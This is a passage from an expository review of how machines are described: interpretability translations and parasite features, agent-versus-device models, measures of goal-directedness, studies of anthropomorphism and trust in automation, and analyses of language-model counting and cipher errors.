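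The reply is a large concession, since it means that an untrained network can carry out a procedure for a task it can't perform. But it relies on the right evidence, the same kind that McCarthy's codebreaker would want. A short translation that keeps working on new inputs is very unlikely to fit by accident, while a long one that fails on them is probably like the stone's dictionary.

New cases also matter when a description is almost right. Suppose the trained network behaves as if one pair of different shapes were the same. We could say that it follows the simple procedure but made a mistake, or that it perfectly follows a procedure with an odd exception. This is a version of Kripke's problem about "plus" and "quus". Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simple procedure may still be the better explanation, for instance if the larger system tends to correct the odd answer.

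Simple translations can mislead as well. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that writes "is" after a singular subject and "are" after a plural one. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female, but connect it to nothing, so it can't affect what the model writes. Suppose this neuron is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and another neuron, which controls the verb, is −0.5 for singular and +0.5 for plural.

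Both "The man next to the counter" and "The woman next to the counter" should be followed by "is". But suppose an experimenter takes the model's state along an axis halfway between the two neurons and replaces its value in the sentence about the man with its value in the sentence about the woman. This adds 1 to both neurons. The neuron that controls the verb goes from −0.5 to +0.5, and the model writes "The man next to the counter are". It looks as though the woman's gender controls the verb, although the unaltered model never uses gender to choose the verb.

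The paper calls such a result a *parasite feature*. It reports finding parasite features in real models using only simple translations, in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that passing the swapping test is necessary but not sufficient for a description to be correct.

### Agents and devices

People also disagree about whether a system has goals, and a goal description can fit for bad reasons too. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposes a way to compare a goal description with a mechanical one using only the system's behaviour. We describe a system as a *device* by giving a rule that determines its next action from what it has sensed and done, and as an *agent* by giving a goal and assuming that it usually takes the best action for reaching that goal. An observer works out how probable each description makes the behaviour, then uses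 Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the system is an agent.

A smaller example than any in the paper makes the calculation easier to follow. A dot on a grid can move north, south, east or west, and an observer sees it move east six times in a row. If the dot moves at random, the probability of six moves east is (1/4)⁶, or about 0.00024.

Suppose instead that the dot has one of 16 equally likely goals and takes the best move 90% of the time. Only one of the goals lies due east, and for the other 15, east is always a bad move. The probability of six moves east is then about 1/16 × 0.9⁶, or 0.033, which is about 136 times higher than for random motion. But if the dot is a simple device that follows one of four equally likely rules, one of which is "always go east", the probability is 0.25, about seven and a half times higher than under the goal description.

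A wall now stands in front of the dot, with the eastern goal just behind it. The dot gets round the wall to the goal by moving north, east, east and south. An agent with that goal could equally well have gone round the other side, so the probability of its first move north is 0.45, and each of the next three moves has a probability of 0.9. The rule "always go east" makes a move north impossible, so for a fair comparison we can let the device make mistakes 10% of the time too.

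| Description | Six moves east | All ten moves |
|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.00024 | 0.00000095 |
| Has one of 16 goals, takes the best move 90% of the time | 0.033 | 0.011 |
| Always goes east | 0.25 | 0 |
| Goes east 90% of the time | 0.13 | 0.00012 |

The goal description is now about 91 times better than the rule that allows mistakes. A more complicated device, such as one that walks round any wall it meets, could do better. But there are many rules of that complexity, so each starts with a lower probability.

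Orseau and colleagues used a larger grid with walls and four coloured balloons as possible goals. Their devices choose each move based on the last move and what is directly in front of them, which allows for about 280 trillion rules. A triangle that went straight to a balloon was about 940 times more probable as an agent than as a device. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, but the method still classified it as an agent because the route was hard to explain without the goal. It classified triangles that ran in circles or followed the walls as devices.

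The result depends on which goals the observer considers. One triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one. When the researchers assumed that an agent keeps the same goal, the comparison strongly favored the device description. When they allowed an agent to change goals occasionally, it favored the agent description even more strongly.

Whether a system is better described as an agent or a device also depends on what counts as a device. Suppose we allow every possible program and give shorter programs a higher probability. One of these programs works out the shortest route to a magenta balloon and follows it. It is only a little longer than a description of the goal, because it adds only the instructions for finding routes. The same instructions would work for any other goal, so the advantage of the goal description can never exceed a fixed amount. Orseau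 and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well as length. But almost everything may then look like an agent, because agents aren't penalized for the computing time they use to find routes, so they propose penalizing agents too.

"Agents and Devices" treats the final probability that a system is an agent as subjective, because it depends on the observer's background knowledge and assumptions. The paper classes a thermostat as borderline, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally simple descriptions. The Go program AlphaGo contains a network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. The network only reacts to the board, but a list of its settings would be enormous, while "it wants to win" is a very short description.

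### Later measures of goal-directedness

Later researchers have tried to measure how strongly a system pursues a given goal. Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a decision is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming that the system is trying to reach the goal. Their example is a mouse in a maze with some cheese. Suppose the mouse chooses between left and right at each junction. If it always turns towards the cheese, the assumption lets us predict each turn with certainty instead of guessing at even odds, which is a gain of one bit of information per junction. If it turns towards the cheese three times out of four, the assumption gives us about 0.19 bits per junction, and if it turns at random, the assumption gives us no information.

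A weak mouse may want the cheese and still fail to reach it. In 2025, Tom Everitt and colleagues therefore proposed measuring a system's abilities first, in controlled conditions, then calculating how well it would do if it used them fully and comparing that with how well it does. Dylan Xu and Juan-Pablo Rivera looked inside the system instead. They trained some networks with frequent feedback and others with rare feedback, assuming that rare feedback produces more goal-directed networks. They then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds apart by the activity of their neurons.

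Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such method can measure goal-directedness objectively. In some of their examples, the mouse's choices make no difference. If a maze has no cheese, every route is equally good for finding it, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as possible. The same is true of a stone that "craves" cheese but can't move, or a mouse that "collects" a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. MacDermott and colleagues already, and reasonably, give a score of zero when the system can't affect whether it reaches the goal. A score of zero in a maze without cheese means only that this maze can't reveal whether the mouse is interested in cheese.

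The problem is harder with two mice that can watch each other. If one of them walks away from the cheese, it may have a poor sense of smell or be bluffing. To interpret the move, the other mouse has to guess what the first expects it to do, and an observer has to work out both sets of guesses. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious limitation in practice, but it doesn't show that the first mouse has no definite goal.

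Looking inside a system may also fail to reveal its goal, since two systems may pursue the same goal with completely different machinery. To test this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's settings which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a weaker objection to Xu and Rivera than it looks, because they used the neurons' activity, not their settings. Also, a network that sorts points into two groups isn't pursuing a goal through a series of steps, as the mouse is.

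### Whether the goals are in the machine

Rajcic and Søgaard's most general objection is about how to state the goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Or it may have learned to look for something yellow. We would predict the same run through the maze from any of these goals, so the run can't show which one the mouse has. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well the system fits the model somebody has chosen for it, and doesn't reveal a property of the system.

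An observer has to start with a list of possible goals, but once the list is fixed, the observer's preferences don't determine which goal predicts behavior best. Suppose a mouse runs to a piece of cheddar. If we replace the cheddar with a yellow sponge, the mouse will run to the sponge if it looks for yellow things, but not if it smells out cheese. Each experiment of this kind rules out some descriptions for every observer who had them on the list. Some finer distinctions will always be untested, such as whether the mouse prefers one brand of cheddar, but the same is true of most scientific descriptions.

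List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, starts from Dennett's intentional stance, as Rajcic and Søgaard do, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He expects many people to find the stance too dependent on the observer, so he treats successful explanation as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it doesn't give them the ability. Physicists believe in gravity because it explains so much, and he thinks we can believe in a system's goals for the same reason.

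List argues that correctly describing an AI system at the level of its algorithm doesn't make it incorrect to describe the system in terms of agency. Similarly, a correct description of a voter's brain cells doesn't make it wrong to explain her vote by what she wants and believes. List is responding to the objection that talk of goals is only a convenience because an AI system is really just carrying out an algorithm.

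This shows only that the two descriptions are compatible, and the second could still be false. A chemist's account of a stone is compatible with the claim that the stone wants to reach the ground, but that is no reason to accept the claim. List therefore needs his further requirement that goals and beliefs make a difference to what the system does. This means that without the goal, the system would not have acted as it did, and that with the same goal in similar circumstances, it would have acted in the same way. For example, a committee member raises her arm because she intends to vote yes. Without that intention she would have kept her arm down, and with it she would still have voted yes if her brain state had been slightly different.

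For some machines, we can test this with the method used for S. Suppose the program that moves the dot stores its target's position in a box, and we change the contents from "eight squares east" to "five squares north". If the dot then goes north, and does so from different starting points and around different walls, the position in the box works as its goal. A program that always moves the dot east has no such box. The test is less useful for a mouse or a trained network, because nobody knows in advance where the target is stored, or whether it is stored separately at all. Rajcic and Søgaard cite evidence that mice keep track of their progress through a task and don't need to represent the final goal. An experimenter can still move the cheese and see whether the mouse changes course.

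List says that we should count a system as a choice-making agent only if doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. He thinks a chess computer fails this test, because we can describe it by a fixed rule that leads from each position to the next. But that rule is short only if it is to choose the move with the highest score, and the score encodes the machine's goal. Without the score, the rule would be a table with a row for every possible position, which nobody could write down or use. List concedes in a footnote that a rule which needs the score may not have eliminated choice from the description. If so, the case for calling the chess computer an agent is stronger than he allows.

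## How descriptions change people's trust and expectations

A description can change how people treat a machine even if the description is false. Researchers often call this a change in trust, but the word covers several outcomes that need not go together. Suppose a woman buys a self-driving car that talks in a friendly voice. She may *like* the car, *rely* on it to steer on the motorway, or be able to *forecast* whether it will brake for a cyclist. She could find the voice irritating and still rely on the car, or love the car and be wrong about when it brakes.

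Most of the experiments described below measured how much people liked a machine or said they trusted it. The work on mistakes and advice comes closer to measuring reliance. Only one study compares people's expectations with what the machines could do.

### Unpredictable machines seem to have minds

Dennett recommended treating a machine as if it had beliefs and desires when this helps to predict it. People also seem to treat machines this way when they have trouble predicting them. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) asked 49 students how often their computers went wrong. Students with more troublesome computers were more inclined to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own, with a correlation of 0.52 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). In a second group of 63 students, computer trouble had a correlation of 0.34 with saying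 that the computer seemed to have beliefs and desires. These correlations don't show that the trouble caused the attributions, since people who know little about computers might have more problems with them and also be more inclined to describe them this way.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which 32 people rated 30 gadgets. One gadget was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Half the participants read that the owner can program Clocky to run away or to jump on her when she presses snooze. The other half read only that Clocky runs away or jumps on her. Each participant saw 15 gadgets with the first kind of description and 15 with the second.

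Participants rated the gadgets from 1 to 7 on having a mind, free will, emotions and so on, giving the unpredictable ones an average of 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. The paper reports an effect size (the difference between averages divided by a measure of how much scores vary) of d = 1.03, which would usually count as large. But dividing by the spread of participants' ratings gives only about 0.3, and both averages are close to "not at all". The descriptions also differed in more than predictability. An owner who can program Clocky controls it, and participants expected much less control over the unpredictable gadgets (2.85) than the predictable ones (5.11), so they may have been reacting to the lack of control.

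In another experiment, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum each typed ten yes-or-no questions to the robot Asimo, whose answers were random and unrelated to the questions. It gave some visitors five yeses and five noes, others eight yeses and two noes, and the rest two yeses and eight noes. A visitor who guessed "yes" every time would have predicted five answers correctly in the first group and eight in the second.

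| Asimo's answers | How predictable it seemed (1 to 5) | How much of a mind it seemed to have (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 yes, 5 no | 2.42 | 1.87 |
| 8 yes, 2 no | 2.88 | 1.57 |
| 2 yes, 8 no | 3.79 | 1.26 |

Visitors saw the most mind in the version that behaved like a fair coin, though the first two rows don't differ significantly on this measure. The researchers had not expected such a gap between the second and third rows. They suggested that "no" may more often have been the right answer to the questions people asked. If so, correct answers may have made the third Asimo look like an ordinary machine that worked.

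People may not mean such statements literally. Waytz and colleagues told participants in the gadget experiment to take the questions literally, and repeated the experiment with 23 volunteers in a brain scanner. The unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in part of the medial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in thinking about other people's minds. But this region is also involved in processing rewards and mistaken predictions, so the scans are fairly weak evidence that anyone believed Clocky had a mind. *The Embodied Hijack*, a theoretical paper on how people respond to AI, cites a review that found users ascribe beliefs and goals even to systems they acknowledge have none.

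Seeing a mind in a machine didn't make people like it more. Participants found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient than the predictable ones, and the museum visitors liked all three versions of Asimo about equally.

In the first of two further experiments on prediction, 63 people watched videos of a robot doing things like clearing dishes. The researchers offered half of them a dollar for each correct guess about what the robot would do next, and this group rated it as having more of a mind (2.20 against 1.65 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.56). The other half made no guesses, so the experiment can't show whether thinking of the robot as having a mind helped people guess correctly.

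In the second study, 42 people watched a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving geometric shapes. They had to describe two of these as if they were human and the other two objectively. Afterwards, they felt they understood and could predict the two they had described in human terms slightly better, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Nobody tested whether they actually could, so the descriptions may have made people feel they understood more without improving their predictions.

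### Names, labels and wording

In a more realistic experiment, reported in *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley randomly assigned 100 people to one of three cars in a driving simulator. The first was an ordinary car that participants drove themselves. The second could control its own steering and speed. The third had the same abilities, but the researchers called it Iris, referred to it as "she" and gave it a recorded human voice. On the second of two six-minute drives, another vehicle pulled out, and only one person, in the ordinary car, avoided being hit.

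On a combined measure of trust, Iris scored higher than the nameless self-driving car (d = 0.48), but not every part of the measure showed a difference. The two cars didn't differ significantly when participants rated how safe they felt and how willing they were to give up control, or in how much participants liked them. The clearest difference was in what the paper calls behavioural trust (d = 0.68), measured by how little participants' heart rates rose after the accident and how calm they looked on video to student raters.

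A calm driver may trust her car, or she may just find a voice soothing. Neither measure captures reliance in the ordinary sense, such as how long a driver leaves the car in control. The closest measure was the share of time people spent looking away from the road, which was less than 3% in both self-driving cars.

The researchers also found that Iris seemed to have more of a mind, and that this statistically accounted for the extra trust. But they measured "mind" by asking how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. Anyone who thinks a car is good at these things already has most of the reasons they need to trust it to drive, so the finding is less informative than it sounds.

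Both self-driving cars had the same abilities, so the name and voice gave participants no good reason to expect safer driving. Participants also blamed the car named Iris and its makers less than the nameless car and its makers (d = 0.44), although the other driver caused the accident in both cases.

Iris talked, whereas in the nameless car the experimenter read out much the same script, so the cars differed in behavior as well as in how people described them. To isolate the effect of a description, researchers have to describe the same machine in different ways.

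Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, tested how single labels affect people's views of a system. In their first study, 397 people each answered questions about one of ten terms. "Artificial intelligence" scored 2.39 out of 5 for human-like qualities such as having intentions, and "computer" scored 1.65. Participants also rated "artificial intelligence" as more capable than "sophisticated statistical model" (4.01 against 3.44). But the label made no significant difference to whether they expected the system to do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. The researchers suggest that people comparing a machine with a human may think of any machine simply as "not a human".

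In the second study, 622 people read about a worker called Chris. Depending on the version, an algorithm, a robot or some other decision-maker evaluated his performance from recordings of his customer calls or chose which piece of factory machinery he should check. Participants rated how much they trusted the decision-maker to do the job well, from 1 to 7.

| Who or what decides | Evaluating Chris | Assigning his work |
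|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

For evaluating Chris, people trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" more than an "artificial intelligence" by 1.19 points, or about one standard deviation, which is a big effect for a change of label. But they trusted the statistical model least of all for assigning his work. These results therefore don't show that technical language generally raises or lowers trust. The task mattered more than the label. Averaged over the six labels for machines, trust was 2.9 for evaluating Chris and 4.9 for assigning his work.

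The term "artificial intelligence" also shows that people don't always trust a machine that sounds capable. It had one of the highest capability scores in the first study but the lowest score for trust in evaluating Chris.

Langer and colleagues took their stories from an earlier experiment by Min Kyung Lee, who had found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a manager to assign work. They also found no significant difference when the machine was called a "robot" or a "computer program", but with the other four labels, people trusted it significantly less than the manager. They conclude that an arbitrary choice of word can decide whether a study replicates. The warning is fair, but the labels may differ less than it suggests. Trust was 0.44 points lower for "artificial intelligence" than for the manager and 0.24 points lower for "robot". Each group had only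 about 45 people, so the 0.2-point difference between the two labels could easily be due to chance.

The machine did not exist, and the participants had almost no information about it except its label. A manager who had used a real one for a month would probably care more about its record than its label.

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested longer descriptions, using advertisements for sixteen imaginary products, each written in a human-like and a mechanical version. The human-like versions presented the product as thinking, acting on its own, having biological parts such as neurons, or communicating. The 954 participants saw the products in pairs, such as two drones or two medical apps, with one human-like advertisement in each pair. They chose the product they would be more likely to trust, or the one they thought would give better results.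 The human-like wording was assigned at random to one product in each pair, so if the wording made no difference, people should have chosen the human-like version about half the time.

When people thought of themselves as users, they chose the human-like version 2,544 times and the mechanical version 2,441 times, or 51% against 49%. If we treat the choices as independent, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the sample is large enough to rule out all but a small average effect. The result was almost the same when people were asked which product would work better.

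An average effect close to zero could still result from effects in opposite directions cancelling out. People tended to prefer the human-like version of recommendation systems and personal assistants, but in the first of the two studies they preferred the mechanical version of the drones. In the second study, the researchers swapped the kinds of human-like wording between products, and people still preferred the human-like personal assistants. This suggests that the type of product mattered more than the type of wording. With so many comparisons, though, a few would probably have reached significance by chance.

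Many participants explained that they had chosen the product they distrusted less. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people". That judgment is about what happens if the machine fails and has little to do with whether the advertisement mentioned neurons. Because participants had to choose one product, the study also counted someone who trusted neither the same as someone who trusted both. It therefore might not have detected whether human-like wording made people more or less suspicious of every product.

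### After a visible mistake

People also have their own expectations of a system, regardless of how it is advertised. In the early 2000s, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues proposed that people often expect automated aids to be nearly perfect. A mistake by an aid then surprises them more than the same mistake by a person, and their trust falls further.

It can be reasonable to lose more trust in a machine than in a person after the same mistake. Suppose a shopkeeper thinks there is a 5% chance that her new till is defective. A working till gets one sale in a thousand wrong, and a defective one gets half its sales wrong. If the first sale is wrong, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a defect from 5% to 96%. She also thinks there is a 5% chance that her new assistant is bad at arithmetic and will get half his sales wrong. A competent assistant gets one sale in twenty wrong, so the same mistake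 raises the probability that he is bad at arithmetic only to 34%. She is right to lose more trust in the till, provided she was right to expect a working till to be so accurate.

Expecting a machine never to make mistakes is reasonable for a till but not for a machine that forecasts under uncertainty, because even the best forecaster available will sometimes be wrong. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested how people respond to such mistakes. Participants could tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or to a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the person. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion". Because money depended on the choice, the study is evidence about what people rely on and not only about what they say.

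Later experiments found limits to the effect. In 2018 the same three researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The results are compatible, because Logg's participants had generally not watched the algorithm make mistakes. People may start out trusting an algorithm more than a person but lose that trust faster after seeing it make mistakes.

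The label might also have affected these results. Langer and colleagues point out that Dietvorst and colleagues described a model to participants as "sophisticated". In the study about Chris, "sophisticated statistical model" was the most trusted label for one job and the least trusted for the other, so an experiment on algorithm aversion might get different results if researchers called the same model a computer program.

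### Experience and intelligence

People are especially tempted to describe language models in human-like terms, but someone may think that a model reasons well without thinking that it feels anything. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) distinguish beliefs about a model's *experience*, such as emotions and consciousness, from beliefs about its *intelligence*, such as reasoning and planning. They studied how these beliefs are related to trust, and preregistered the study by recording their plans in advance.

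*The Embodied Hijack* reports that the two kinds of belief predicted trust in a model's advice differently. A researcher who combined them into a single score for seeming human could miss their relationship to trust. This is a reason to be careful with the earlier experiments. The gadget study put free will and emotions into one score. The driving study's questions were mainly about being smart, anticipating and planning, so its results may reflect apparent intelligence more than apparent feelings.

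A link between believing that a language model is intelligent and trusting it doesn't show which came first. Someone who has had good advice from a model may come to trust it and then conclude that it is intelligent. To find out whether the belief changes the trust, researchers would have to change what people believe about the model while keeping its advice the same.

### From one answer to the next

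People who use a language model rarely have a list of what it can do, so they try a few questions and guess the rest. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studies how people make these guesses and what happens when they act on them.

In one example, a model can do arithmetic and nothing else. A second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good at everything, but a user who tries both may correctly conclude that the first can only do arithmetic and wrongly conclude that the second can do all mathematics. If she asks the first model 100 arithmetic questions, and the second 100 questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, the first gets every question right and the second gets 200 out of 300.

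In symbols, let h(x | f) be the share of a user's questions to model f that are question x, and let t(x, f(x)) be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model's performance in use is

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x)),

with the sum taken over all questions. An ordinary test uses the same questions for every model, so a model that answers everything its rival can answer never scores lower. In use, h depends on the model, and the ranking can be reversed. The researchers prove that this is possible for any two such models, provided that each gets some questions right and some wrong. It is easy to see why. In the worst case, the user asks the better model only questions it gets wrong and the other model only questions it gets right.

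To see how people generalise in practice, the researchers ran an online survey with questions from 79 sets of test tasks, on subjects such as mathematics, law and literature. Respondents first estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. Each respondent did this for 15 pairs of questions, without being told which model it was.

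For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimate. They might expect a model that can do college physics to manage elementary mathematics, but conclude nothing about its knowledge of Japanese literature. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and used more of these as the survey went on. They collected 18,972 responses. In the final set of 492 pairs, 43% changed people's beliefs, but the researchers had aimed for about half, so this figure doesn't measure how often people generalise in everyday use.

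Researchers could predict from the wording of two questions whether people would change their estimates, which suggests that people generalise in fairly consistent ways. People judge each other's expertise in much the same way, and this usually works because almost anyone who can do multivariable calculus learned single-variable calculus first. A language model need not acquire abilities in that order. Similarly, a cashier who has coins of 1, 3 and 4 and always gives the largest coin that fits will use the fewest coins possible for 5 and 7 but not for 6.

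How sure a user should be before asking a model a question depends on how much she would lose from a wrong answer. If a right answer gains her a dollar and a wrong one loses her a dollar, she should ask any question that the model is more likely than not to get right. If a wrong answer loses her 99 dollars, she should ask only when she is more than 99% sure the model will be right. When the possible loss is small, she will ask about many things, and a model that knows more will usually serve her better. When it is large, she will ask few questions, and it matters most that her confidence in the model is justified on those.

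Vafa and colleagues compared how well several language models answered the questions people would choose to ask them. Larger models did better when mistakes did little harm, but more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones when mistakes did serious harm. A short interaction with one of the largest models tended to make people overconfident about what else it could do.

Of these studies, only this one tests people's expectations against a machine's real answers, but it doesn't observe anyone relying on a machine. The researchers used people's predicted beliefs to calculate which questions they would ask. Each respondent also saw only one answer before revising her estimate, while a regular user sees hundreds and may learn where a model tends to fail. GPT-4 is now old, and newer models may fail in different places.

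The survey also used the same description throughout, so it can't show whether people would have been more cautious if they had thought of the model as a text predictor rather than something that knows mathematics. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same answer from the same model but describing the model differently to each. Both groups would forecast which of a hundred new questions the model will get right, and the researchers would count the correct forecasts.

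## Language models as text predictors and as agents

When someone types "I wrote a" into a language model such as GPT-4, a computer turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by large tables of numbers, called matrices, one layer after another. The result is a probability for each piece of text, or *token*, that could come next. A token may be a whole word or part of one. "Letter" might get a high probability and "waffle" a low one. The computer picks a token, adds it to the text and starts again.

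The numbers in the matrices come from training. A computer runs the model on vast amounts of internet text and repeatedly adjusts the matrices to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. Companies then usually train the model further to follow instructions and answer questions.

A chatbot built this way fits at least three descriptions: it multiplies matrices, it predicts text, and it behaves like an assistant trying to help. All three may be true, but they lead people to different expectations, some of which researchers have tested.

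### What the matrices predict

The mechanical description of a language model is little help in predicting its output unless someone runs the model. For example, language models have often miscounted the letters in a word. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) proves that exact counting is possible from tokens, although receiving tokens instead of letters is a popular explanation for these errors. If "strawberry" arrives as "straw" and "berry", the number of r's is 1 + 2 = 3. There are only finitely many tokens, so a network could store the number of r's in each and add up the counts for a word. Experiments are needed to find out whether a particular network does this.

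Theory also didn't help Dai and Fan (2026) determine how many identical items language models can count, so they measured it in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They gave each model a row of repeated symbols, such as the letter a separated by commas, asked how many there were, and lengthened the row to find the point beyond which the model was usually wrong. Across 205 models, the median for this limit was 50 items and the highest was 627. Accuracy stayed near 100% up to the limit, then typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch about a tenth as long as the limit.

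Dai and Fan compared 77 models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. The median change in how far a model could count was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens when it reasoned. In theory, a model that writes out intermediate steps can compute far more than one that answers immediately. Their explanation for the lack of improvement is that a note such as "20 so far" is useless if nothing distinguishes the twentieth item from the others. The model can't mark its place in the row, as a person could with a pencil.

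Dai and Fan also looked inside six models whose matrices are public. A simple formula could recover the running count from the numbers in each layer. Beyond the limit, the estimate from an early layer still rose with the true count, while the estimate from the last layer fell. When they changed the recovered count at the last token of the question, the answer almost never changed. This is surprising, because changing box 4 in the adding machine changed its answer. When they shifted the count across all the items in the row, halfway through the layers, the answer changed in three of the six models. So someone with complete access to a mechanism may still have to find out by experiment which parts of it affect the answer.

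### What the training task predicts

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tried to predict a language model's mistakes from the task it was trained on, autoregression, which means predicting the next token from the previous ones. Biologists reason similarly about animals. Clark's nutcracker hides thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, so we would expect it to remember places well, and it does better on tests of spatial memory than a related bird that relies less on stored seeds.

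A text predictor has to find a likely output for a given input. By Bayes' rule, the best output is the one that maximises

P(input | output) × P(output).

The second factor is how common the output is in general. This shouldn't matter when only one answer fits the input, as in counting or decoding a message. But a trained network only roughly estimates which answers fit, so McCoy and colleagues expected it to favour common answers even when the task has nothing to do with probability.

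Suppose a model is counting a list of 29 letters. Its estimate makes 29 twice as likely as 30, but the number 30 is four times as common in text. The model then favours 30 by two to one and gets the answer wrong. If the list has 30 letters and the estimate favours 30 by two to one, the model favours 30 by eight to one and gets it right. These numbers are invented, but *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in GPT-4, which was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when it was 29.

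The main example in "Embers" is a cipher called rot-13, which shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet. People use it online to hide spoilers and the answers to puzzles. McCoy and colleagues took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, made a less likely version of each by replacing some of the words, and made a third version by shuffling most of the words in the second. One set of three was:

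- Are they now building a bridge of their own?
- Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?
- Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?

Decoding takes the same steps for all three kinds of sentence. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

The researchers also predicted that models would do worse at rare tasks than at common ones of the same difficulty, and that an unlikely input would reduce performance less than an unlikely output. GPT-4's results mostly matched these predictions.

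| Task | Easier case | Correct | Harder case | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | ordinary sentence | 51% | unlikely words | 13% |
| Put a list of words in reverse order | answer is an ordinary sentence | 97% | answer is unlikely words | 53% |
| Encode in rot-13 | ordinary sentence | 21% | unlikely words | 11% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | common version | 42% | rare version | 23% |

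GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent. When McCoy and colleagues used a shift of 12 instead of 13, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A mistake in following the steps would have produced gibberish. A clerk who shifted the letters by 11 places, for example, would have started with "Xfmm". A person who can decode one message can usually decode one that uses a different shift, but GPT-4 often couldn't. Similarly, Vafa and colleagues' second model could do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus.

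McCoy and colleagues predicted that some cases would be harder than others for a language model, but they didn't claim that it couldn't do them. They also didn't claim that a model calculates the two factors in Bayes' rule, only that its behaviour should resemble that of a system that does. Their description is at Marr's top level, so it doesn't specify the steps the model takes.

### Whether newer models make the same mistakes

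"Embers" considered only training on text. OpenAI also trained o1, released in 2024, to solve problems by writing a chain of reasoning before answering. If training shapes a model's mistakes, this additional training should have changed them. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that o1 was far better than GPT-4 at decoding but still did better when the answer was a probable sentence. It was right 92% of the time for the most probable sentences and 47% for the least probable.

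With o1, the difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks nearly disappeared. For example, o1 could form acronyms from the second letter of each word (99.9%) about as well as from the first (100%). But near-perfect scores can hide a difference in difficulty, so the researchers made some of the tasks harder. When o1 had to sort words that all began with "i", it did noticeably better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more tokens on the second-letter acronyms than on the first-letter ones.

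Atbash is a cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that it is less common in training text than the Caesar cipher, which shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, as rot-13 does. Atbash should therefore be harder for a text predictor. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested both ciphers, with these results.

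| Model | Rot-13 | Atbash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 38% | 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (trained to reason) | 73% | 59% |
| o1 (trained to reason) | 60% | 79% |

The prediction holds for the first three models and fails for o1. However, Li and colleagues didn't name the cipher, so each model had to work out the rule from three examples. Atbash may be easier to recognise, so o1's result is only weak evidence that the model had stopped depending on what was common in its training text.

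Dai and Fan's counting test covers more recent models, including Claude Fable 5, which counted correctly up to 317 apart from a few errors. Below its limit, a model is nearly always right whether or not the answer is a round number, so a model with a limit of 50 can usually count both 29 and 30 items correctly. Beyond the limit, many of the wrong answers are round numbers that have little to do with the true count. McCoy and colleagues would expect this from a text predictor that has lost count.

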